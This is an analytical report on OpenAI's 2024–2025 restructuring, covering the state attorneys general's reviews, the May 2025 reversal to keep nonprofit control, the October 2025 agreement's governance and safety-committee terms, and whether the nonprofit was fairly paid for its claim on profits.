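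OpenAI's lawyers gave California's attorney general more detail the following May. They said GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Google planned to spend $75 billion in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, and Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary equity. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up in the hands of a few companies with no charitable purpose.

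OpenAI also complained that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people who would finance the mission, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business. Yet in 2019 OpenAI had presented the same restriction on the board as a protection for the public and had warned investors about it in their paperwork.

Under the December plan, the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leaders and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

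The nonprofit would have become a rich charity with a minority stake in an AI company. It would have had no more say over the company's models than any other shareholder with a stake that size, and none of the three fields named for its charitable work concerned AI safety. The attorneys general would also have lost influence. They supervise charities, so they can oversee a business only through a charity that controls it, as Not For Private Gain pointed out.

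OpenAI's December announcement named the mission as the new corporation's public benefit, so the campaign overstated its case when it wrote that OpenAI had not committed to this. The weakness was that the directors would have had to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, and no charity could have replaced them if they did so badly.

OpenAI had a strong case for issuing ordinary shares, but its case for ending nonprofit control was weak. It had argued that it needed to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise funds, according to an April 2025 Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The conduct of SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new backer, suggests otherwise. Two days after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, Altman said SoftBank stood by its commitment, according to The Decoder's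 *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, while the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors, according to TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands*. Other investors may have cared more about control.

### The reviews in Delaware and California

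Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion and before it had published any plan. She told OpenAI's lawyers in writing that her office needed to examine the terms of any conversion before it took effect. She added that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration".

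When Axios revealed the letter three weeks later, Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, said any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit "continues to exist and thrive" and receives "full value for its current stake", but he made no promise about control. Axios also reported that legal experts thought OpenAI could find a way to convert and that Delaware had a reputation for light regulation. So OpenAI could reasonably expect to satisfy the state by paying the nonprofit a fair price. It announced the December plan eleven weeks after the review began.

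Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, and she worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice said that since the review began she had sought to keep the nonprofit in control, put the safety mission ahead of profit and see that the nonprofit was treated fairly. Days later she told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her role was to make sure the original charitable purpose continued and the charity had enough money to fulfil it. Nonprofit control served the first of these goals, but both accounts date from after the settlement, and OpenAI's public exchange with her in 2024 was about assets and their value.

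Bonta's investigation may have begun in the spring of 2024, since he said in October 2025 that it had lasted a year and a half. It was public knowledge within weeks of the December plan, because Johnson (2025) reported on it for the news site CalMatters in January 2025. Johnson also interviewed Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who wanted the state to work out how large a premium a for-profit OpenAI would owe. Weissman called Bonta's office "a serious regulator of nonprofits" and predicted that a spin-off this large could not go ahead without its careful review. He said Public Citizen had been making its arguments for a year and a half.

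### Musk's bid of $97.4 billion

In February 2025 a consortium led by xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Taylor testified in 2026 that the offer had surprised him because it came six months after Musk sued OpenAI. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. The Mendocino Voice reported that at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk in a way that implied Musk would have run the assets for profit.

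Musk's offer was awkward for OpenAI, even though the board was free to refuse it. Press reports in January had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's figure. Directors who give up a charity's control of a business have to obtain fair value for it, and buyers usually pay more for control than for a minority holding. Anyone who thought the nonprofit was selling too cheaply could now point to a written offer, although a bidder who wants only to obstruct a rival may name a price he does not expect to pay.

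The petitioners did so in April, when they asked Bonta to have the assets properly valued. OpenAI found its best answer only after reversing course. Its lawyers wrote on 15 May that the bid would have been irrelevant even if genuine, because the restructuring now involved "no change in control". The reversal freed OpenAI from having to put a price on control of a laboratory that might build AGI. OpenAI has never given this as a reason for keeping the nonprofit in charge, but its lawyers very likely saw the advantage.

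### Petitions, letters and a court brief in April 2025

Public opposition grew quickly in April. On the 9th a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, labour groups and foundations, now known as EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, value OpenAI's charitable assets and hand them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. The coalition argued that OpenAI had failed to protect those assets and was violating the terms of its tax exemption.

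The petitioners cited as precedent California's actions in the 1990s against nonprofit health providers that had become for-profit companies. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the state had relied in those cases on a statute that covers only health facilities. That distinction was correct, but it did not defeat the petition, because the general duty to protect charitable assets applies to every charity.

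Within days, a group of former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in support of Musk's lawsuit. They wrote that the nonprofit's control was "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy, a "fundamental safeguard" of its purpose, and "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". Unlike outsiders, they could describe from experience how OpenAI had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit them.

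On 15 April Bonta's office refused Musk relator status, which would have allowed him to sue in the state's name, but kept its own investigation open. The same day, OpenAI announced advisers to a new nonprofit commission, including Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union. The commission was to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work and had no say over who would control the company.

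Later that month, Not For Private Gain sent its open letter to both attorneys general. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that the plan's opponents by then included Nobel laureates, former employees and community groups. The letter focused on control, which no payment to the charity could replace. It quoted Brockman as saying that the "true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it.

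That quotation is central to the dispute because it concerns OpenAI's purpose. If that purpose were to build AGI, losing investors to Google or Meta would be a failure in itself, and almost any structure that raised enough money could be justified. If its purpose is a good outcome, OpenAI has to show that it would still treat the public better than its competitors would, even without nonprofit control. OpenAI relied on its record and on the mission it would write into the new corporation's papers. The campaigners thought that a company with ordinary shareholders and no charity controlling it would come to behave like its competitors, so the public would gain little if it beat them.

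### The reversal of 5 May and the letter of 15 May

OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and be a large shareholder. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, reported this as a change of course after months of work on the earlier plan. The change was partial, since OpenAI would still create a public benefit corporation, issue ordinary shares and abolish the profit cap.

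Few of the other parties were satisfied. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* reported that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called the new plan a "transparent dodge" and that Microsoft had not yet agreed to it and was still negotiating its stake and share of revenue. A week later, Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general that the new plan was "identical in most respects" to the old one. The nonprofit had managed the business directly, but under the new plan it might only choose directors, who would no longer owe their first duty to the mission. Lawfare's account of the letter also singled out this change in the directors' duty as a flaw. The attorneys general would also have less to supervise, since their authority extended only as far as the nonprofit's.

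OpenAI supplied some of the missing terms in its letter to Bonta on 15 May. The nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. A sale of the company or a change in its mission would also require the nonprofit's consent.

The same letter is less reliable about earlier events. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was accurate by 15 May, but the petition was dated 9 April and correctly described the plan then on OpenAI's website, which was for the new corporation to run and control the business. The lawyers themselves wrote that the board had decided "this month" to keep the nonprofit in charge. They also quoted the former employees' brief as evidence that the 2019 structure contained strong safeguards, although the former employees had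 written it to stop OpenAI from removing the safeguard they praised.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the opposition. The letter accused "powerful detractors", including Musk, of having "sponsored a false narrative". Later in 2025 OpenAI used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena several groups that had criticised it, including the advocacy organisations Encode and The Midas Project, for information about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was supporting them. Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and critics called the subpoenas intimidation. A subpoena can be a legitimate way to test such a suspicion, but answering one is expensive for a small charity. The subpoenas came too late to affect the May decision, though the attorneys general were still negotiating the final terms when the first arrived.

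### What brought about the reversal

OpenAI attributed its change of plan to conversations with "civic leaders" and discussions with the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the officials more credit, writing that OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Campaigners' accounts differ. Not For Private Gain credited the attorneys general with having "extracted 20 concessions" by the time the restructuring closed. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, by EyesOnOpenAI members Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), puts their own coalition first, at least in its headline.

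Each party had reasons to tell the story as it did. OpenAI still needed both attorneys general when it thanked them in May, elected officials benefit from credit for standing up to a powerful company, and campaigners need to show supporters that campaigning works. But OpenAI, the officials and Not For Private Gain all treat the attorneys general as important, although they agree on little else. The powers each party held also suggest that the attorneys general were important.

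| Party | Power over the restructuring | Main steps before 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's attorney general | Could sue to stop it | Opened a review in October 2024 |
| California's attorney general | Could sue to stop it | Investigated; refused to let Musk sue for the state |
| Microsoft | Could refuse its consent | Negotiated over its own stake and revenue |
| SoftBank and the investors of 2024 | Could withhold or reclaim money | Set deadlines for a restructuring |
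| Musk | Could ask a court to stop it | Sued; bid $97.4 billion |
| Coalitions and former employees | None of their own | Petition, court brief and open letter |

Microsoft could have blocked the plan, but it was bargaining for better terms for itself, and there is no sign that it wanted the nonprofit to stay in control. Musk's lawsuit was a real threat, though a court might have found that he had no right to sue over a charity's affairs. The attorneys general clearly had that right, because the law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets.

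Delaware's review had been public since October 2024 and California's investigation since January 2025, so the April petition cannot have started either, and the strongest version of the campaigners' claim is wrong. Public Citizen's earlier letters may have helped start California's investigation, but Jennings attributed Delaware's review to news of OpenAI's plans.

The reason OpenAI gave way in May in particular is harder to identify. Delaware's review was already under way in December and did not deter OpenAI then. By May, the attorneys general had spent four more months examining the plan, Musk had named a price, SoftBank had set a deadline, and the coalitions had made control a public issue. The reversal came five weeks after the SoftBank agreement and 26 days after the petition. These events were too close together to infer from their order how much each contributed, and the talks between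 OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices were private.

Investors set the SoftBank deadline to hurry OpenAI along, but it probably also strengthened the attorneys general. They no longer needed to win a case, because a lawsuit that dragged on through 2026 could have cost OpenAI $20 billion whatever the verdict. Bonta alluded to the possibility of a lawsuit when the deal closed in October. "We will not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan," he said in a statement that TipRanks' *California AG says will not oppose OpenAI's recapitalization plan* reproduced.

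OpenAI also gave up fairly little by keeping the nonprofit in control. Doing so met the objection that the attorneys general were best placed to take to court, and it still let OpenAI give investors the ordinary shares they had asked for. If SoftBank had insisted on a company free of nonprofit control, OpenAI would have faced a much harder choice and might have fought the attorneys general.

The campaigners most likely influenced the outcome through the attorneys general. They supplied legal arguments and testimony from former staff, and made it politically easier for two elected officials to oppose one of the most valuable companies in the country. They may also have helped shift the argument from the price of the nonprofit's stake to its control of the business. If Jennings and Bonta had declined to act, the petition and the open letter would have had no legal effect, and OpenAI would have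 had little reason to abandon a plan it had already defended in public. Both offices would still have been investigating without the campaigners, but they might have settled for a larger payment to the charity.

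## What did the attorneys general obtain in October 2025?

OpenAI had agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but had settled few of the details. Jennings and Bonta negotiated them over the next five months, and each put the result in writing. The California agreement, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), has 28 numbered paragraphs and was signed by a lawyer for each side. In the Delaware statement, issued a day later, Jennings said she would not object to the restructuring, on conditions that OpenAI accepted. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and traced nearly all of them to both documents.

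In return, Bonta promised not to object, provided that OpenAI had given him every material fact (¶22). He also bargained for the state's economy. Six of the agreement's nine opening recitals concern OpenAI's jobs, growth and benefits in California, and its first paragraph commits OpenAI to keep both headquarters there. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded that November, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement, mentioned press reports that California officials had believed an implied threat by OpenAI to leave the state. Altman denied making such a threat, but the blogger Zvi treated his denial with suspicion in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Fear of losing the company may help explain why both attorneys general, who could have sued, settled for less than the nonprofit had before.

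### Class N shares and the mission

Only the nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it powers that its 26% of the ordinary shares would not. Its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them (¶2). The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval (¶7) to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
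- merge, sell itself or sell its material assets as a whole;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create shares that carry a vote in the election of directors, apart from some issues of Class B shares;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the nonprofit as holder of the Class N shares.

These approvals protect the nonprofit's position but do not let it run the business, since they do not cover budgets, products, lobbying or the choice of chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman directly. Now it would have to persuade the company's directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. Zvi was otherwise fairly satisfied with the control terms, but wanted the nonprofit to have direct power over the chief executive because the extra step could matter in a fast-moving situation.

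The nonprofit keeps these powers only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may give those shares up. Zvi asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to do so. The agreement partly guards against this by requiring the nonprofit to notify Bonta's office before it consents to a change of control or to an amendment that weakens the shares. The requirement does not list surrendering the shares, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that giving up the right to choose every director was not a change of control.

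It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI would have agreed to without pressure from the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. Companies often use such rights to protect founders from outside shareholders. If the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company's management, Class N shares would protect that management from Microsoft and other large investors.

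The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit (¶3). The nonprofit's mission remains as stated in its certificate "as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the wording on the closing date but does not forbid later changes. Changing the company's mission would require the nonprofit's approval and notice to Bonta's office. The nonprofit could reword its own mission without that notice, but the two missions would then differ unless the company also changed its mission.

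The company must also publish the Charter (¶4). According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings required the company to use the Charter's principles. OpenAI did not put the Charter into the company's certificate, where it would have bound the directors more tightly.

### The mission-only rule and the Safety and Security Committee

The old operating agreement required the people running the business to put the mission first in everything. Not For Private Gain had warned that this duty would lapse by default in a public benefit corporation. Paragraph 8, the mission-only rule, restores the duty for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The company's directors may not consider shareholders' returns "or any other interest" when deciding those issues.

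OpenAI wrote this rule into the article of the company's certificate that states the mission. The company therefore cannot remove it without the nonprofit's approval, and the rule would still bind the directors if the California agreement ended. The rule also protects the directors, since a shareholder would have little basis to sue one for ignoring profits as the certificate requires.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions, and OpenAI must send that contract to Bonta's office. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within OpenAI's normal risk limits.

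At the time of the restructuring, the committee had four members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. Altman had already left the committee. The chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees, and receives everything its directors regularly receive.

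Four part-time directors cannot follow the work of thousands of employees without help. Under paragraph 13, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, models, research and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Whitmer thought the committee could use this clause to borrow the company's employees and computing power for its investigations.

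That would help considerably, but a borrowed engineer would still be checking the work of colleagues and managers he would later return to. The committee would be more independent with its own staff, but the agreement does not require the nonprofit to hire any. Whitmer called it "a big failure mode" to leave the work to four volunteer directors.

### Directors, reports and the attorneys general's access

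When the restructuring closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". The agreement required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board (¶14). Whitmer would have preferred perhaps two directors in common and the rest separate.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their different duties (¶21). The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

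A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement (¶15). But the board decides who meets that test. OpenAI classed D'Angelo and Bret Taylor as independent although each ran a business that bought its models. Boards commonly handle such conflicts by asking a director to disclose them and, where necessary, to stay out of a vote, but that works less well when the possible conflict concerns the company's main product.

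The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (¶17), a requirement Delaware law does not impose on public benefit corporations. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available four times a year, or more often if needed (¶18). OpenAI must also supply timely information for these meetings.

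The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to the most serious changes (¶19). These are a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a material weakening of the Class N shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed (¶20). The notice gives him time to act but no veto, so if he objected and OpenAI went ahead, he would have to ask a court to stop it.

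Disputes over the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (¶24). The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. It has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone (¶27). But a future attorney general could release OpenAI in writing, without a court's approval or a public hearing.

### The three structures compared

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the structures.

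| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit managed the business | The nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers | The nonprofit appoints and can remove directors, approves certain changes and can halt a model's release |
| Priority of the mission | First in all decisions | Directors would have balanced it against shareholders' returns | The only consideration on safety and security; balanced against other interests elsewhere |
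| Attorneys general's oversight | Over the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Over the nonprofit's use of its powers and OpenAI's compliance with the written terms |

The outcome resembles the 2019 structure much more closely on safety than on anything else. Oversight is harder to compare. The attorneys general can now supervise less of the business, but they have meetings, reports and specific promises to check. Before 2024 they had wider authority, but outsiders could not tell whether they were using it.

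### If the committee wanted to delay a profitable model

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that it expects to earn billions of dollars in its first year. The model has passed the tests in the company's safety policy, but the committee is worried about how well the model can break into computer systems and wants three more months of testing.

The committee can require the delay without showing that the model exceeds a risk limit, and it is not allowed to weigh the lost revenue against the danger. The company's directors must also judge the matter by the mission alone. Kolter would hear their arguments as a nonvoting observer at their meetings.

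The company could still defend a commercial decision as serving the mission, by arguing that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead or that the revenue would pay for safety research. The mission-only rule allows both arguments, and both may sometimes be right. But a director whose real concern was the share price could also use them, and an outsider would find it hard to tell. Not For Private Gain therefore called for the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons in writing at the time of important decisions.

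If the committee kept refusing to approve a model's release, no published rule would let the company's board overrule it. Releasing the model anyway would breach the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The nonprofit could then sue or replace the company's directors, but most of the nonprofit's own directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting to dismiss themselves.

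The nonprofit's board has a better chance of reversing the decision, because a board can ordinarily change the membership and powers of its own committees. OpenAI must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority (¶11), but not of a change in its members. The board could replace Kolter with a more accommodating chair, as long as the new chair was a director of the nonprofit and not of the company. Altman would have one vote in that decision. If the directors did this to protect revenue, they would breach their duty to the mission, and an attorney general could take them to court.

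Shareholders other than the nonprofit have less power. The company's certificate lets them remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could defeat the attempt by voting with the nonprofit. If new share issues reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%, a removal it opposed would still need the support of holders of about 78% of the other shares.

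Even a successful vote would not get the model released. On a company board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the nonprofit would appoint all three replacements. Shareholders could not remove anyone from the nonprofit's board, so D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could lose their company seats and remain on the committee, and Kolter had no company seat. The threat of a vote might still influence directors, because few would want investors to campaign publicly for their removal.

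The committee has authority over OpenAI and the businesses it controls, which do not include Microsoft. The California agreement has no clause on whether Microsoft could release a model it already had rights to under its licence while the committee was holding back OpenAI's own release. The safety guardrails in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may settle this, but their terms are not public.

### The limits of "safety and security"

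The strongest terms the attorneys general obtained depend on a phrase that neither document defines. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly raises a safety issue, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers a military contract, a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence, or a decision to give safety research less computing power.

The mission-only rule applies to "all actions and decisions" that the committee's members take in that role. Whitmer thought this wording at least supports an argument that the committee decides for itself what falls within its remit. On that reading, its members are extremely powerful, because they could treat almost any release as a safety matter. But the committee's right to block the company comes from a contract, and the contract may define the phrase more narrowly.

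The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose statement Zvi quoted, warned that commercial pressure might lead OpenAI to class pricing, partnerships, release timing and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. The mission-only rule would then govern only a few decisions with little money at stake. This was a prediction, and the group gave no evidence that OpenAI had done so. But OpenAI does have an incentive to do it, because its directors may consider profits in any decision classed as ordinary business.

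Outsiders could settle part of the argument by reading three documents, but OpenAI has kept them private:

- the contract that gives the committee its approval right;
- the Support and Services Agreement, which governs what staff and resources the company must provide;
- the nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority.

Not For Private Gain (2026) still asked for the contract's definition and the resolution that September. Bonta's office is entitled to the approval contract, so OpenAI has not hidden its terms from the official best placed to enforce them. But the public, whom the nonprofit exists to benefit, cannot check whether he is enforcing them. Companies normally have to publish their most important contracts when they list on a stock market, but OpenAI's June 2026 filing was confidential.

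Outside safety and security, the company's directors can weigh the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying against a law that would make AI safer but cost the company money. The directors could consider that cost, unless they treated lobbying itself as a safety issue. They could also consider shareholders' returns when deciding what to charge for a model or how widely to share the wealth it produced. The attorneys general protected the mission's goal of preventing harm far more than its goal of sharing benefits.

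### Whether the nonprofit's control is illusory

On the day OpenAI announced the outcome, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". He compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves the interests of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

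Weissman overstated the point, because the board had dismissed Altman in 2023, if only for five days. Kolter later testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, though the public does not know when or why it did so. Still, Weissman's objection concerns conduct more than law, and better legal terms cannot fully answer it, because another approval right will not make a reluctant board willing to confront the company.

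The attorneys general defended the outcome mainly by pointing to its terms. Jennings emphasised that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta predicted that "safety will be prioritized" and called protecting children his top priority (Claims Journal, 2026). The terms support Jennings's claim better than Bonta's emphasis on children. The agreement's only paragraph on teenagers commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to them and to others (¶12), but specifies no measure or standard.

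Both officials also presented their own vigilance as part of the safeguard. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI". Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". Their oversight answers Weissman better than the nonprofit's formal powers do, because it does not rely on directors who also serve the company. However, it depends on who holds the two offices and how much attention they can give one company.

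A listener to the 80,000 Hours interview made a more favourable case for the deal. The listener argued that the nonprofit's old control had been complete on paper, but OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years and nobody had taken its authority seriously. People might use narrower powers more often if they had recently negotiated them and officials were watching. Whitmer found this reasonable and considered the outcome far better than the December plan. He still thought it was a bad deal compared with what OpenAI was supposed to be, and would have preferred to hold OpenAI to its original purpose.

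The listener's argument is strongest on the release of models, where the committee has a specific power and may not consider profit. It is weaker elsewhere, because the nonprofit gave up real authority and received little in return except the right to choose directors. Even on releases, the agreement lets the committee halt a model but does not specify when it must. An attorney general who thought the committee had wrongly approved a model would have to prove that its members had breached their duty, and they could defend almost any careful decision as their honest view of what the mission required.

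## Was the nonprofit fairly paid for its claim on profits?

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for 26% of the company and a warrant. It gains if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success or pays out its profits slowly, but loses a great deal if OpenAI soon earns the enormous profits the caps were designed for. Whether the price was fair overall depends on figures OpenAI has kept private. The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, but it has paid out well under 1% of them.

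### What the nonprofit gave up and received

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had a small stake, which Not For Private Gain put at about 2% of the equity, citing a 2023 press report. This may well be the same interest as the 2.2% of agreed payments that David Schizer described at Musk's trial. The nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was potentially worth far more, but it had no market price.

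In January 2025 the Financial Times reported a figure of about $30 billion for the nonprofit's stake. *Not For Private Gain* calculated that this was 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation, or 9% at the higher valuation OpenAI was then seeking. By September 2025 OpenAI expected the stake to exceed $100 billion, according to Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI Nonprofit and PBC*. When the deal closed, Taylor valued the nonprofit's new shares at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion.

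Part of that rise came from the company's growing value. At $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth $44 billion to $96 billion, so the larger percentage added between $34 billion and $86 billion. The attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit, since fair payment was one of Jennings's stated aims. Musk's much higher bid probably helped too.

Microsoft did better than the nonprofit relative to what each had been promised. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft could receive at most $92 billion, or $110 billion after the first 20% increase in 2025. It received shares worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune, with no cap on what they might earn. The nonprofit had been entitled to everything left after Microsoft and the others reached their limits, but it received slightly less than Microsoft.

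Some of the difference has a commercial explanation. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and its cap would have risen past $135 billion in 2027 anyway. But Microsoft could also veto the restructuring, which gave it a strong bargaining position.

### The warrant

The warrant would let the nonprofit buy more shares at a set price. OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the company's share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". It adds that the amount depends on how far the share price exceeds the set price "at expiration (15 years)". On this wording, only the share price in about October 2040 matters.

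Not For Private Gain read the warrant's condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years. It warned that the nonprofit would then favour speed when the public needed caution, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. Taylor's announcement promised more shares "as OpenAI's for-profit reaches a valuation milestone", which could support that reading. However, OpenAI's more detailed description of the warrant refers to the price at expiration, and the contract itself is private.

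Suppose the share price reaches twelve times its 2025 level in 2032 and falls back to six times by 2040. The nonprofit collects if a rise at any point within 15 years is enough, but gets nothing if only the final price counts. The first reading gives it a reason to want the required price reached early, even through a temporary boom. Under the second, delaying a model by six months in 2027 would barely reduce the warrant's value unless the company permanently lost ground to a competitor. OpenAI's wording therefore weakens the campaign's objection.

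The warrant also rewards gambling. It is worth nothing at expiration if the share price has risen ninefold, and a great deal if it has risen thirtyfold. Its holder would therefore prefer a one-in-five chance of the thirtyfold rise to a certain ninefold one, although an ordinary shareholder should choose the certainty. The nonprofit's ordinary shares are worth much more than the warrant and give it a reason to be cautious, and the mission-only rule forbids considering either holding when deciding safety questions.

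A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. It would value the company at $5 trillion even if OpenAI issued no new shares. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers, but the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025 gives some indication. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a report by The New York Times, which obtained the filing. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) describes the total as including warrants.

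If $26.8 billion is the value of the warrant itself, a standard option-pricing formula gives a rough estimate of how many shares it covers. The estimate depends heavily on volatility, meaning how widely the share price swings from year to year. With a set price of ten times the year-end price, interest rates of 4% and volatility of 40% to 60% a year, the warrant would cover shares equal to 10% to 24% of the company. That would be significant, as OpenAI says, but only if the company becomes worth many trillions of dollars.

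### When the old claim would have been worth more

The 2023 agreement makes it possible to compare the nonprofit's old claim on profits with its new stake. Of the $275 billion needed to meet every target, about $269 billion was for parties other than the nonprofit. The comparison assumes that those parties are paid first, that the company pays everything at once, and that the nonprofit's new stake stays at 26%. It leaves out inflation, the warrant, the nonprofit's own small target and everyone who invested after 2023.

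The old claim is then worth the total payout minus $269 billion, and the new stake is worth 26% of the payout. The two are equal at a payout of about $363 billion. The caps were to rise by 20% a year, so this break-even payout rises at the same rate.

| Total payout | Old claim, no increases | Old claim, 10 increases | Old claim, 20 increases | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (modest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | $52 billion |
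| $2 trillion (large) | $1.7 trillion | $335 billion | 0 | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion (enormous) | $19.7 trillion | $18.3 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| Payout at which the two are equal | $363 billion | $2.3 trillion | $13.9 trillion | |

If OpenAI pays out a modest sum, the nonprofit gains from the exchange, because its old claim was last in line and would have paid nothing. If the payout is large, the nonprofit could gain or lose, depending on how soon the money arrives. If the payout is enormous, the nonprofit loses trillions of dollars in every column. A warrant of the size estimated above would then raise its share to roughly a third of the company, worth between $6 trillion and $7 trillion, still far less than the old claim would have been worth.

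The investors of 2024 and 2025 promised $46.6 billion. If OpenAI had kept the old structure and capped their returns at five times that amount, they would have had a prior claim to $233 billion, and the crossing point without increases would have risen from $363 billion to $678 billion. The multiple of five is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not disclosed these investors' terms.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, as Transformer reported. He reasoned that the nonprofit was selling the promise of AGI going well, which would be worth trillions, and should not sell it cheaply. In a later post, he wrote that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion.

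The October 2025 price does not clearly support him. If a buyer had paid $500 billion for the company under the 2023 terms, with one 20% increase, the other parties would have taken $323 billion, leaving $177 billion. Returning the later investors' $46.6 billion without any profit would have reduced this to about $131 billion, almost exactly what the nonprofit received. Any profit for those investors would have left even less.

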